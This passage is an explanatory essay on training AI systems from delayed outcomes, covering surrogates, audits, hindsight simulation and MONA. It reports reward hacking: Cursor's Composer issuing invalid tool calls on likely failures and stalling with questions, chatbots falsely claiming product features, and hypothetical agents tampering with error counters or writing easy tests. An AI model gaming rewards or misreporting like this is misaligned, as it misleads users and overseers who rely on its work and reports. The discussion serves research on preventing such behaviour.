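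Turtel and colleagues work for a company that sells tools for generating such data. Their result is still impressive for so few examples, but they didn't have to wait for outcomes, because all the events had already happened. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does wait. At 8 p.m., a model searches the web and forecasts events due the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three openly available models became more accurate over successive rounds. The daily cycle is possible because the designers chose questions that resolve within a day, so the results don't show whether similar training would work with a six-month wait.

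Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, trains on what its users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

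0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss fewer unwanted ones.

That is a real improvement for the user, but accepting a suggestion is barely a delayed outcome. The programmer accepts it before running the code, so accepting is more like a thumbs-up vote. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor uses slightly later outcomes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports a randomised comparison in which training on users' responses made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to persist in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common. Cursor can release a retrained version every five hours because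 most feedback arrives within an hour of the edit.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Outcomes vary by luck, so a comparison needs many of them. Suppose a company wants to know whether version A of a model, which succeeds at 60% of tasks, is really better than version B, which succeeds at 50%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (80% power). The number of outcomes needed for each version is roughly

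n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that match the two risks. Here n is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 tasks for each version and 770 altogether. Small differences are expensive because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 tasks per version.

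Unrelated errors also raise the number of plan changes needed to compare the patches. To tell patch A's error rate of 1% from patch B's 2%, the company needs about 2,300 plan changes per patch. The tax mistake raises the rates to 3.5% and 4.5%. The gap is the same, but detecting it now takes about 6,000 plan changes per patch, which is all the company has.

Detecting a difference in a rare outcome takes even more data. Distinguishing Meta's click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would take about 120,000 views per model if every view were independent. Views of the same advertiser's ads are not independent, which adds to the uncertainty in Meta's result. Jiang and colleagues say purchases are the real goal, but they used clicks because purchases are far rarer and noisier. If one view in 1,000 led to a purchase, detecting a 6.7% relative improvement would take about 3.6 million views per model.

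Preference ratings look very cheap beside this. To show that raters prefer version A, when they actually do so 70% of the time, the company needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.7 − 0.5)²

or about 47 comparisons. A few raters can finish those in an afternoon, while 770 outcomes may take months to arrive.

But the 47 comparisons show only which version raters prefer, not whether either version works. A rater might instead learn only whether each version succeeded at a task, and toss a coin when both succeeded or both failed. If version A succeeds 60% of the time and version B 50%, and their failures are unrelated, this rater would prefer version A just 55% of the time, and the company would need about 780 pairs to detect that preference. Real raters can prefer version A 70% of the time because they respond to features they see in every output. Those features may be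 what makes version A succeed more often, or they may be its layout and tone, and collecting more ratings won't show which.

### Bad luck and bad decisions

A single outcome can badly mislead people about the decision behind it. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), Xu and colleagues point out that 70% forecasts are well calibrated if about 30% of the events don't happen, so one event can't show whether a 70% forecast was good.

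In training, a single outcome can reward an overconfident forecast more than an honest one. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) defines the Brier reward as −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the honest forecast is 70%, but a forecast of 100% gets a higher reward 70% of the time. When the event happens, the honest forecast loses 0.09 and the overconfident one loses nothing. When it doesn't, they lose 0.49 and 1. The honest forecast still does better on average, losing 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the overconfident one.

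A model that trains on the same outcomes for too long can learn the wrong lesson from them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100%, and describes this as a likely sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Xu and colleagues add that rewarding a single outcome can produce reasoning that rationalises it.

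People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students thought the decision was better when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died. They knew everything the physician had known, so the result gave them no new information about the quality of the decision. Students who were asked agreed that the result shouldn't count, but it influenced them anyway.

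Hindsight ratings are open to the same bias. Suppose the reviewer chooses the patch that is safer under every tax rule anyone expects, but the government then announces an unexpected rule and the patch fails. A manager who sees the wrong invoices may conclude that the reviewer chose badly. That can be a reasonable guess if the manager doesn't know how the reviewer decided, because the failure is some evidence of a bad choice. It is a mistake if the manager has the reviewer's notes and can see that the reasoning was sound. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over thousands of similar decisions, so outcome bias does the most damage when a company judges a few large, one-off decisions.

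### When the outcome never arrives

Missing outcomes do little harm if they are missing at random. The missing reports from undercharged customers were a problem because the kind of error determined whether anybody reported it.

During training, the policy may influence which outcomes are missing from the data. Cursor's Composer agent reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, and the company originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Because those examples were discarded, the failures never lowered its reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits fell until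 Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Developers have to decide how to score a missing forecast, and no choice is neutral. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* describes two rules for when the model fails to give a usable probability. One sets the reward at −1, the same as for a forecast that was certain and wrong. The other sets it at −0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%, so a model with no idea of the answer loses nothing by leaving the question blank.

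The forecasting systems also discard questions when they can't find a clear result. This is less dangerous, because a model that forecasts the temperature in Dallas has no influence over whether a website publishes it. But the models are then trained and tested on questions with clear public answers, so their scores may not carry over to vaguer ones.

### Proxies and a changing world

An outcome is often a surrogate, an early measurement that stands in for a later and more important one, such as a click for a purchase or pressing Tab to accept a suggestion for useful code. GitHub originally designed its Copilot coding tool to maximise the acceptance rate. *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters programmers keep, and reports a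 20% improvement on this measure alongside a 12% higher acceptance rate.

Characters that survive in the final code are better evidence of quality than the keypress that accepts a suggestion, but bad code also survives when nobody notices the problem. For example, a patch that overcharges every customer by a penny would score very well if the error went unnoticed. GitHub also runs tests on the code and asks programmers for their opinions, which is sensible because these checks have different weaknesses. Even so, an early version of its training produced overlong suggestions with too many comments, and the company had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

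Waiting for a better outcome creates a different problem, because the world may change in the meantime. Meta's test ended in April 2024, but the paper appeared in July 2025, two years after the release of Llama 2, the model the team had trained. The 6.7% result is sound, but it applies to an old model. The ten-week test was also too short to show whether people eventually tire of the new style of advertisement. Jiang and colleagues trained on past click data, and they note that a system that kept learning from new results could adapt better to new trends.

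The model also changes during training. Cursor's training method for Tab needs data from the current model, so each update makes earlier data less suitable. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain therefore release a new version and collect fresh data every hour and a half to two hours. If the company had to wait six months to see whether a suggestion was good, it would be training on data from a model it had since replaced many times.

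### Crediting the right action after a delay

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result, and the result doesn't show which of them mattered. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) compares this to someone staying dry in an afternoon shower because they took an umbrella that morning. A person easily connects the umbrella to staying dry, but a learning program's data also includes everything that happened in between.

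They studied the problem with a simple game in which a piece of fruit falls down a grid for 39 steps and the player moves a paddle to catch it. A catch earns 1 point at the end and a miss loses 1. At every earlier step, the player also receives a random reward unrelated to how well it plays. The researchers could change delay and noise separately. They lengthened the delay by freezing the paddle early, so that only the first four moves counted in the hardest version. They increased the noise by raising the random rewards from 0.5 points either way to 1.5.

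The noise can easily hide the result. A catch and a miss differ by only 2 points, but over 38 steps the smaller random rewards typically shift the total by about 3 points in either direction, and the larger ones by about 9.

A standard method of reinforcement learning, which gives more credit to actions close in time to a reward, failed almost entirely when the delay was long and the noise was high. With high noise but a short delay, it was competitive with the researchers' new method. With low noise, it was the best of the three methods tested at nearly every delay. In this game, a long delay did serious harm only when many irrelevant rewards arrived during it. Most long delays outside a laboratory are similarly noisy, including six months of billing with a change of tax rate in the middle.

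The new method learns to guess, from a later reward, which action the player took earlier. It then weights the reward for each action by

P(action, given the later reward) / P(action)

Suppose a coding agent chooses each of the two patches half the time, and 80% of double charges come from patch A. The weight is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for B, so most of the blame goes to patch A. If half of the complaints about a slow website come from customers on patch A, both weights are 1, and the complaints don't count against one patch more than the other.

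When noise was high, this method performed well at every delay. Ramesh and colleagues found that it lagged behind the standard method when noise was low, and lagged far behind in a simulated moon landing where the reward depends on speed, tilt and ground contact together. They suspect that the program failed to match rewards to the actions that produced them. A company with only two patches can avoid most of this difficulty by recording which patch produced each invoice, but an agent that makes hundreds of small edits to the same program leaves no such simple record.

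## What can stand in for a long wait

If the company in the billing example asked its reviewer to judge the two patches again after six months, the rating would be better informed but might be of little use, because by then the company may have replaced the AI system that wrote them. The reviewer would have forgotten the patches and would have to reread them, now mixed in with later changes to the program. Somebody would also have to gather the complaints and corrected bills, which could easily cost more than the original review.

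Following up with users is even harder. Luettgau and colleagues could ask people about their well-being weeks later because they had recruited them for a study, but developers seldom learn what happens to ordinary users after a conversation. It would also be wrong to let people lose money or health from bad advice so that a developer can find out how harmful it was. Liang and colleagues give both problems as their reason for simulating consequences instead.

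Companies that run large websites have long had this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that their companies care most about results over a quarter or a year, but that experiments long enough to measure those results are rarely feasible. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Experiments also have to share the available users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) explains that testing a new version of a chatbot at Meta takes seven days, and that a typical experiment covers only a few of the versions teams would like to compare.

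### When an early measure is good enough

Most companies therefore use a surrogate. Medicine has long done the same, for example by measuring the size of a tumour in a cancer trial instead of waiting to see how long patients live. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for a valid surrogate. Once the early measure is known, knowing which treatment somebody received must add nothing to the forecast of the outcome:

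P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

In the billing example, W is the patch that handles a customer's account, S is whether the first invoice was right, and Y is the number of wrong invoices over six months. The condition holds if, among customers whose first invoice was right, later errors follow the same pattern under patch A as under patch B, and the same is true among customers whose first invoice was wrong.

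This condition can fail because the patch affects later results in a way that the early measure misses. Patch A might contain a fault in annual renewals, which a first invoice would not reveal. The condition can also fail when a hidden cause affects both the early measure and the later result. On a website, people with a lot of free time click more this week and are also more likely to be active next year, so clicks predict later activity even if a change that raises clicks has no effect on it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such causes leads companies to overestimate long-term benefits. In the worst case, a change raises early engagement but lowers the number of people who stay, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

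### Combining several early measures

One early measure rarely captures everything that matters later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single forecast, using two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who got which treatment and what happened soon afterwards. The second is a set of older records with the same early measures and the late outcome, which need not show who got which treatment. The researchers use the older records to learn how the early measures predict the outcome, and then apply that formula to the people in the experiment. With a simple linear formula and two early measures, the estimated long-term effect is

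effect = b₁ × (difference in measure 1) + b₂ × (difference in measure 2)

Suppose the company's old records show that a customer with a wrong first invoice goes on to have 3 more wrong invoices over six months than other customers, and that a customer who calls support in the first month has 0.5 more. These are the weights b₁ and b₂. The company then assigns customers to the two patches at random and waits a month:

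| Per 100 customers | Patch A | Patch B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first invoices | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Calls to support | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

The estimated effect of choosing A over B is 3 × (1 − 2) + 0.5 × (8 − 4) = −1, or one fewer wrong invoice per 100 customers over six months. One early measure favors A and the other favors B, so the index weights each by how well it has predicted errors in the past.

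The old records also have to be comparable with the experiment, meaning that the same early results lead to the same later ones in both. Suppose callers in the old records usually had a real billing problem, but patch A changed the invoice layout, and the extra calls come from confused customers whose bills are correct. A weight of 0.5 is then far too high for the extra calls. If those calls predict no errors at all, patch A's true advantage is 3 invoices per 100 customers, not 1.

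With only these two datasets, no statistical test can confirm the assumptions, because nobody has recorded both the treatment and the late outcome for the same people. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a case where they had both, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s that assigned welfare recipients at random. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over the next nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's late results and built the index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places, ignoring who had been in the programme. They compared the index with a simple estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last for all nine years.

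| Early data used | Simple estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After 18 months, the simple estimate was nearly double the true effect because the programme got people into work quickly and the benefit then faded. The index allowed for this and came very close to the true effect, but with only three months of data it did worse than the simple estimate. The method shortened a nine-year wait to 18 months, but these data give no reason to think it could have shortened the wait to a few weeks.

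The good result also depends heavily on the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped the Prentice condition, 18 months of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. The comparability assumption failed a direct test, though the discrepancy was only about one point. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. This is wise, because one success in job training is weak evidence for how an index would perform in billing software or medical advice.

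### How often early and late results disagree

Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues were fairly relaxed about using surrogates. Most thought that changes rarely look good early and turn out to be bad, or the reverse. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the early value of the same measure that matters later.

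In the job-training study, the simple estimate got the size of the effect badly wrong but always had the right direction. Platforms mostly need the direction, to decide whether to launch a change, so this result need not contradict that study. Two months is also a short time to wait for a reversal.

The exceptions are more worrying for AI. Participants said that reversals are more common when a change affects content quality. Facebook once removed some of its penalties on clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. A chatbot that learns to flatter its users is probably more like clickbait than a new button on a page,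 so the reassuring average may not apply to it.

The average may also be too reassuring for websites. Companies usually stop an experiment when the early results are terrible, so they have much less evidence on whether such results predict bad long-term ones.

### What happens when a policy trains on the early measure

A surrogate that works well for comparing finished outputs can stop working when a developer trains on it. Suppose the company rewards its coding system for patches with a low index, and the system learns to delay the price adjustment for a mid-month change until the second invoice. Every first invoice is now correct. If one customer in 100 used to get a wrong first invoice, the index falls by 3 wrong invoices per 100 customers, but the same double charges appear a month later.

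The formula was accurate for the old patches, in which a wrong first invoice signalled careless code. Training favours anything that lowers the index, whether or not it prevents the errors that the index used to predict. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement raises clicks without raising interest. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website should reduce the error, though a policy trained on both measures could learn to raise both without raising purchases.

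Workshop participants called this "metric gaming". One described a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, and then sends people a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer means that people like the product.

The danger grows with the number of attempts. The coding system has little chance to exploit the index's weaknesses when a company uses the index only to choose between two patches, but training on it for thousands of steps amounts to a search for those weaknesses, even if the company doesn't intend one.

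*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), which compared policies for targeting customers, offers some evidence that a surrogate can stand in for a long wait, at least for policies simpler than a language model. A policy trained on revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice, while one trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue performed about as well as one trained on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the last comparison had little power to detect a difference.

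### Auditing a random sample

A company can check a surrogate while still using it. Suppose an index forecasts that 4% of customers on a new patch will get at least one wrong invoice within six months. The company releases the patch, picks 400 customers at random and, six months later, has an accountant recalculate all their invoices from that period. If the forecast is right, about 16 customers should have had a wrong invoice, and the number would rarely exceed 24 by chance. If the accountant finds 28, the index's forecast is too low for this patch and the company has to correct the index.

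The sample has to be random, since an audit of complaints would miss most of the undercharged customers. The coding system must also have no way to tell which accounts the company will audit, or it could learn to be careful only with those. The audit still takes six months, but the company doesn't have to delay decisions while it waits.

Random audits are much better at checking averages than at finding rare, serious errors. If one customer in 1,000 suffers a serious error, a sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including an affected customer. For a 95% chance, the company would need to audit about 3,000 customers.

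*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) turns this kind of audit into a procedure for language models. A cheap AI judge scores every answer. The developer gets expensive, trusted labels for a small random share of the answers and uses them to fit a curve that converts the judge's score S into a forecast f(S) of the trusted label Y. For each new model, the developer collects a few more trusted labels and tests whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero. If it isn't, the developer must fit a new curve or stop quoting absolute scores for that model.

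They tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot. With trusted labels on 5% of the answers, it ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time. One version had instructions to be unhelpful, and its trusted labels averaged 0.31 below the forecast, so the audit flagged it. Each new model needs its own audit because the curve that fitted the ordinary versions well would have overrated the unhelpful one.

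However, the "trusted" labels in this test came from OpenAI's GPT-5, not from users or late outcomes. The experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can stand in for an expensive model's labels. A developer could replace GPT-5's labels with six-month results and use the same arithmetic, but the cheap model's scores may be much less closely related to those results than to GPT-5's labels.

Li and colleagues checked their surrogate against later behaviour. They trained a model on Meta's logs to predict whether a user would come back within six hours of a conversation. To evaluate a new version of the chatbot without showing it to users, they had it answer 4,832 fixed prompts and averaged the predicted chance of return. They then used past experiments to fit a formula that converts a difference in this score into a change in users' engagement over seven days.

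Li and colleagues froze the formula and compared its predictions with 113 results from eight later experiments. The raw score pointed clearly in the wrong direction 31 times, while the calibrated score never did. On F1, a standard accuracy measure that accounts for both missed changes and false alarms, the raw score reached 34.3% and the calibrated score 81.1%. This is strong evidence that a surrogate needs calibration against real results before anyone trusts it. The predictions were worse when the two versions were similar in overall capability, and such close comparisons are usually harder to settle in other ways too.

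Seven days is still a short time, and engagement is a commercial goal that can differ from output quality. People may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem, because it didn't, or because it is pleasant to talk to. An audit can confirm that a surrogate predicts the outcome a company chose, but not that this outcome is a good measure of quality.

Auditing a surrogate requires at least a few long experiments to compare it against. The workshop's participants agreed that even a few are very useful for testing a surrogate, and that a surrogate usually works only for changes similar to the ones it was derived from. Audit results could also help determine raters' pay, but that would create other problems.

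### Showing raters a simulated future

Liang and colleagues propose a way to get hindsight ratings without waiting. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates what happens after a conversation, and the rater sees that simulation before giving a rating. They first released the work in January 2025 and published it in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

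The method distinguishes two estimates of how well things will go for the user. The foresight value is the average benefit the rater expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the average benefit a simulator predicts from its own information about the world.

Suppose a television with the right screen is worth 1 to a customer and one with the wrong screen is worth −1. If the chance that the screen is right is p, buying the television is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. A chatbot's cheerful description leaves the customer 90% sure that the screen is right, so the foresight value is 0.8. The simulator, which has only the product information, estimates the chance at 20%, so the hindsight value is −0.6. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by sounding more confident, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value.

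For this to work, what the chatbot said must affect the simulated outcome only through what the customer buys, which is how advice has consequences in real life. If the simulator were also given the conversation, a false claim about the screen might lead it to describe a delighted customer at home, and the chatbot would be rewarded for the false claim. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

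The training loop in their main experiment goes as follows:

1. A simulated customer receives a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and talks to the chatbots of two shops. The chatbots can see a table of product features that the customer can't.
2. After each conversation, the customer chooses one of three products or buys nothing.
3. The simulator reveals whether the chosen product meets the requirement.
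4. A simulated judge considers both conversations and their outcomes and picks the better shop.
5. The chatbot trains on these preferences, either through a reward model or directly on the pairs.

For ordinary RLHF, the researchers left out the third step, so the judge chose a shop without learning the outcome. They trained on 10,000 pairs each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. The chatbots were Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B served as both the judge and the simulator.

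Liang and colleagues also worked out how much a rater can miss if the simulation stops too early. Let γ be the weight each step gives to the next, and suppose the benefit at any one step varies by at most 1. After N simulated steps, the unseen future can change the comparison between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The calculation assumes the simulated steps are accurate, so it covers only the error from stopping early.

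### How the shoppers fared

Liang and colleagues measured whether advice helped by giving each buying decision a utility. Buying a product that misses the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Otherwise, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have it, but the product table doesn't specify the resolution of B ($1,010). If B lacks 8K, C is the cheapest suitable choice, so a customer who buys C scores 1, one who buys A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77, and one who buys B scores −1. The ordinarily trained chatbot said that B had 8K resolution and recommended it, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

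The measure treats overpaying as a mild fault and buying an unsuitable product as a serious one. It does not count how much money the customer lost on an unsuitable product, and it assumes that only the stated requirement and the price matter.

In the simulated shop, the ordinarily trained version of Llama-2-7B received nearly perfect ratings but had an average utility of −0.71. Hindsight training lowered the ratings but raised average utility to 0.18.

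The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person received one of ten shopping tasks and a randomly assigned chatbot, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided what to buy. They rated the service straight away. Buyers then learnt whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

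| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One of the chatbots left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. But the two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either one.

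The difference in utility is large, but the evidence is weaker than 200 participants would suggest. The researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance, so people with the same task and chatbot saw replies from the same small set. That makes the study closer to a test of ten tasks than of 200 separate conversations. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight version did consistently better across the tasks, which is more reassuring than their very small p-values. The study did not include the original Llama-3-8B, so it shows that training on simulated hindsight works better than training on immediate ratings, but not how much it improves on a chatbot with neither kind of training.

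### How far the result reaches

The participants were real people, but the ratings used in training came from a language model. Liang and colleagues checked this simulated judge by asking 30 people to compare the shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the model in every scenario, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is a good sign, but the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 70%. We also learn little about customers with unusual tastes from a check against majority votes.

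The chatbots were small even for early 2025, and the outcomes were very simple. A simulator can check a product table to see whether a television has 8K resolution. It would have no such table for the effect of a break-up message on two people's lives, which would be far harder to simulate. The authors say that long chains of cause and effect will need a more adaptive kind of simulation.

A simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than it may seem, because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on the chatbot's words and so give it no incentive to mislead anyone. They tested this by replacing the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the small chatbot's own underlying model. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

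The argument is correct but incomplete, because the chatbot still influences what customers buy. Suppose the simulator wrongly assumes that every television over $1,400 has 8K resolution. A chatbot could then earn a high reward by steering customers towards expensive televisions, and training would lead it to exploit this mistake just as it would a human rater's blind spot. Hiding the conversation from the simulator stops the chatbot from creating new errors in the forecast, but the chatbot can still exploit existing ones. Some researchers instead worry that a very accurate simulator would teach models to pursue distant results by means that no rater would approve of.

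Hindsight is also limited to what happened to the customer. In a failure described by Liang and colleagues, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentions only the $950 model, and the customer buys it. The utility is 770 / 950 = 0.81, but the customer has no regrets, because the dishwasher works as promised and nobody mentioned the cheaper one. The researchers also trained a version with full hindsight, in which the simulated customer learns about every product. Full hindsight would expose the omission, but outside a simulated shop people rarely find out how the alternatives would have turned out.

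Later work by the same group makes this failure look more important. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied how the same chatbots trained on immediate ratings mislead people. When a product lacked a feature, the share of answers claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% before this training to 67.9% after. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Training also nearly doubled the harm to customers from answers that were literally true but misleading. Recommending the $950 dishwasher without mentioning the cheaper one is a similar fault, and the study did not test whether hindsight training prevents such answers. There seems to be no independent replication of hindsight training so far, either with larger models or with people supplying the training ratings.

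Simulation may work best for software. The company could run each patch through six simulated months of renewals, refunds and tax changes, then show the reviewer the resulting invoices. The simulator would mostly do ordinary accounting, which leaves much less room for error than a language model's prediction about a person's life. But it would include only the tax changes that somebody had thought of.

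### Better simulated users, and real ones

Simulating people is harder, and several teams are trying to do it more faithfully. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated users on logs of real conversations. At each turn, the simulated user produces its next message, private thoughts and a numerical rating of the assistant. These users behaved more realistically than language models merely prompted to act like users. As a source of rewards, they worked as well as separate AI judges and used less than half the computing. But they rate the assistant during the conversation, so their ratings are a faster substitute for immediate human ratings and contain no information about consequences.

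A simulated user can also seem convincing without being accurate. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) observes that a description of a user may look reasonable and still leave out what is needed to reproduce that person's behaviour. Its method simulates a conversation from the description, compares it with what the real user did, and revises the description to correct the differences. Developers who simulate consequences could use the same kind of check by comparing some simulated outcomes with real ones as they arrive, which would be another use for random audits.

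*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses real users' follow-up messages instead of simulation. In its example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, then has to repeat that the answer must be only YES or NO. The method adds this complaint to the model's input and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of its first answer. Words that become less likely were probably part of the problem, and training discourages them. This hindsight is real and arrives within minutes, but it covers only what users notice and mention during the conversation. It would miss a double charge that a customer finds in the fifth month, because the customer will complain to the billing department rather than to the AI system that wrote the patch.

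## Why some researchers want ratings made before the outcome

Hindsight simulation shows the rater more of the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind recommend the opposite for AI systems that work through a task in many steps. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), they propose that an overseer rate each step by how likely it seems to lead to good results, and that training use this rating and never the results. Training optimizes one step at a time, but the overseer considers each step's consequences as far ahead as possible. The overseer's approval can come from preference ratings, single scores or a reward model trained on either.

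Some researchers worry that a system trained on results may learn to tamper with them. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for having few wrong invoices on record after six months. The agent could write a careful patch, or it could spend the first week changing the program that counts wrong invoices so that it misses them, and then write whatever patch is quickest. A reviewer who sees the spotless record six months later would rate this work highly, but one who had to approve the change to the counting program in the first week would probably question why it was needed to fix billing.

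### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, a policy takes one undesired action that gets a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user in a single reply. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to get a high total reward. The coding agent, for example, can get a perfect record with little work by writing a careless patch and changing the error counter, but it gains nothing from the careless patch if the counter works, or from changing the counter if the patch is sound.

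The team expects multi-step hacks to be much harder to catch. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can damage the checks on later ones, and an agent can reach situations that no person has seen. The best-known example of a baffling strategy is the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is imperfect, a strange strategy that earns a high reward may be brilliant or a hack, and overseers may be unable to tell which.

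Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, as Cursor did when its agent issued invalid tool calls. This only works for hacks that somebody notices. MONA is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even when nobody would recognise them.

### What the training counts

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it. At step i of a task with T steps, it looks for the action that makes the first of these two sums as large as possible on average, while MONA uses the second:

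ordinary training: r(i) + γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T)

MONA: r(i) + A(i)

Here r(i) is the immediate reward for step i, and γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before it. A(i) is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much step i improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

Suppose an agent writes tests for a billing patch, then writes the patch and is rewarded for the share of those tests it passes. The overseer's approval is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for easy ones. The agent's patch would pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the easy ones. In ordinary training with γ = 1, the total reward is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for thorough tests and 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, only the approval scores count when the agent chooses which tests to write, so it learns to write thorough ones. The overseer has to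 rate easy tests at least slightly lower, but doesn't have to foresee that they would let a bad patch through. If the two approval scores were reversed, MONA would teach the agent to write easy tests.

Chatbot training often works this way already. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, said that RLHF as developers usually do it is a kind of MONA, because it optimises a single response at a time. The proposal matters more for agents that work for hours or days. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for an hour and rating whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the final result.

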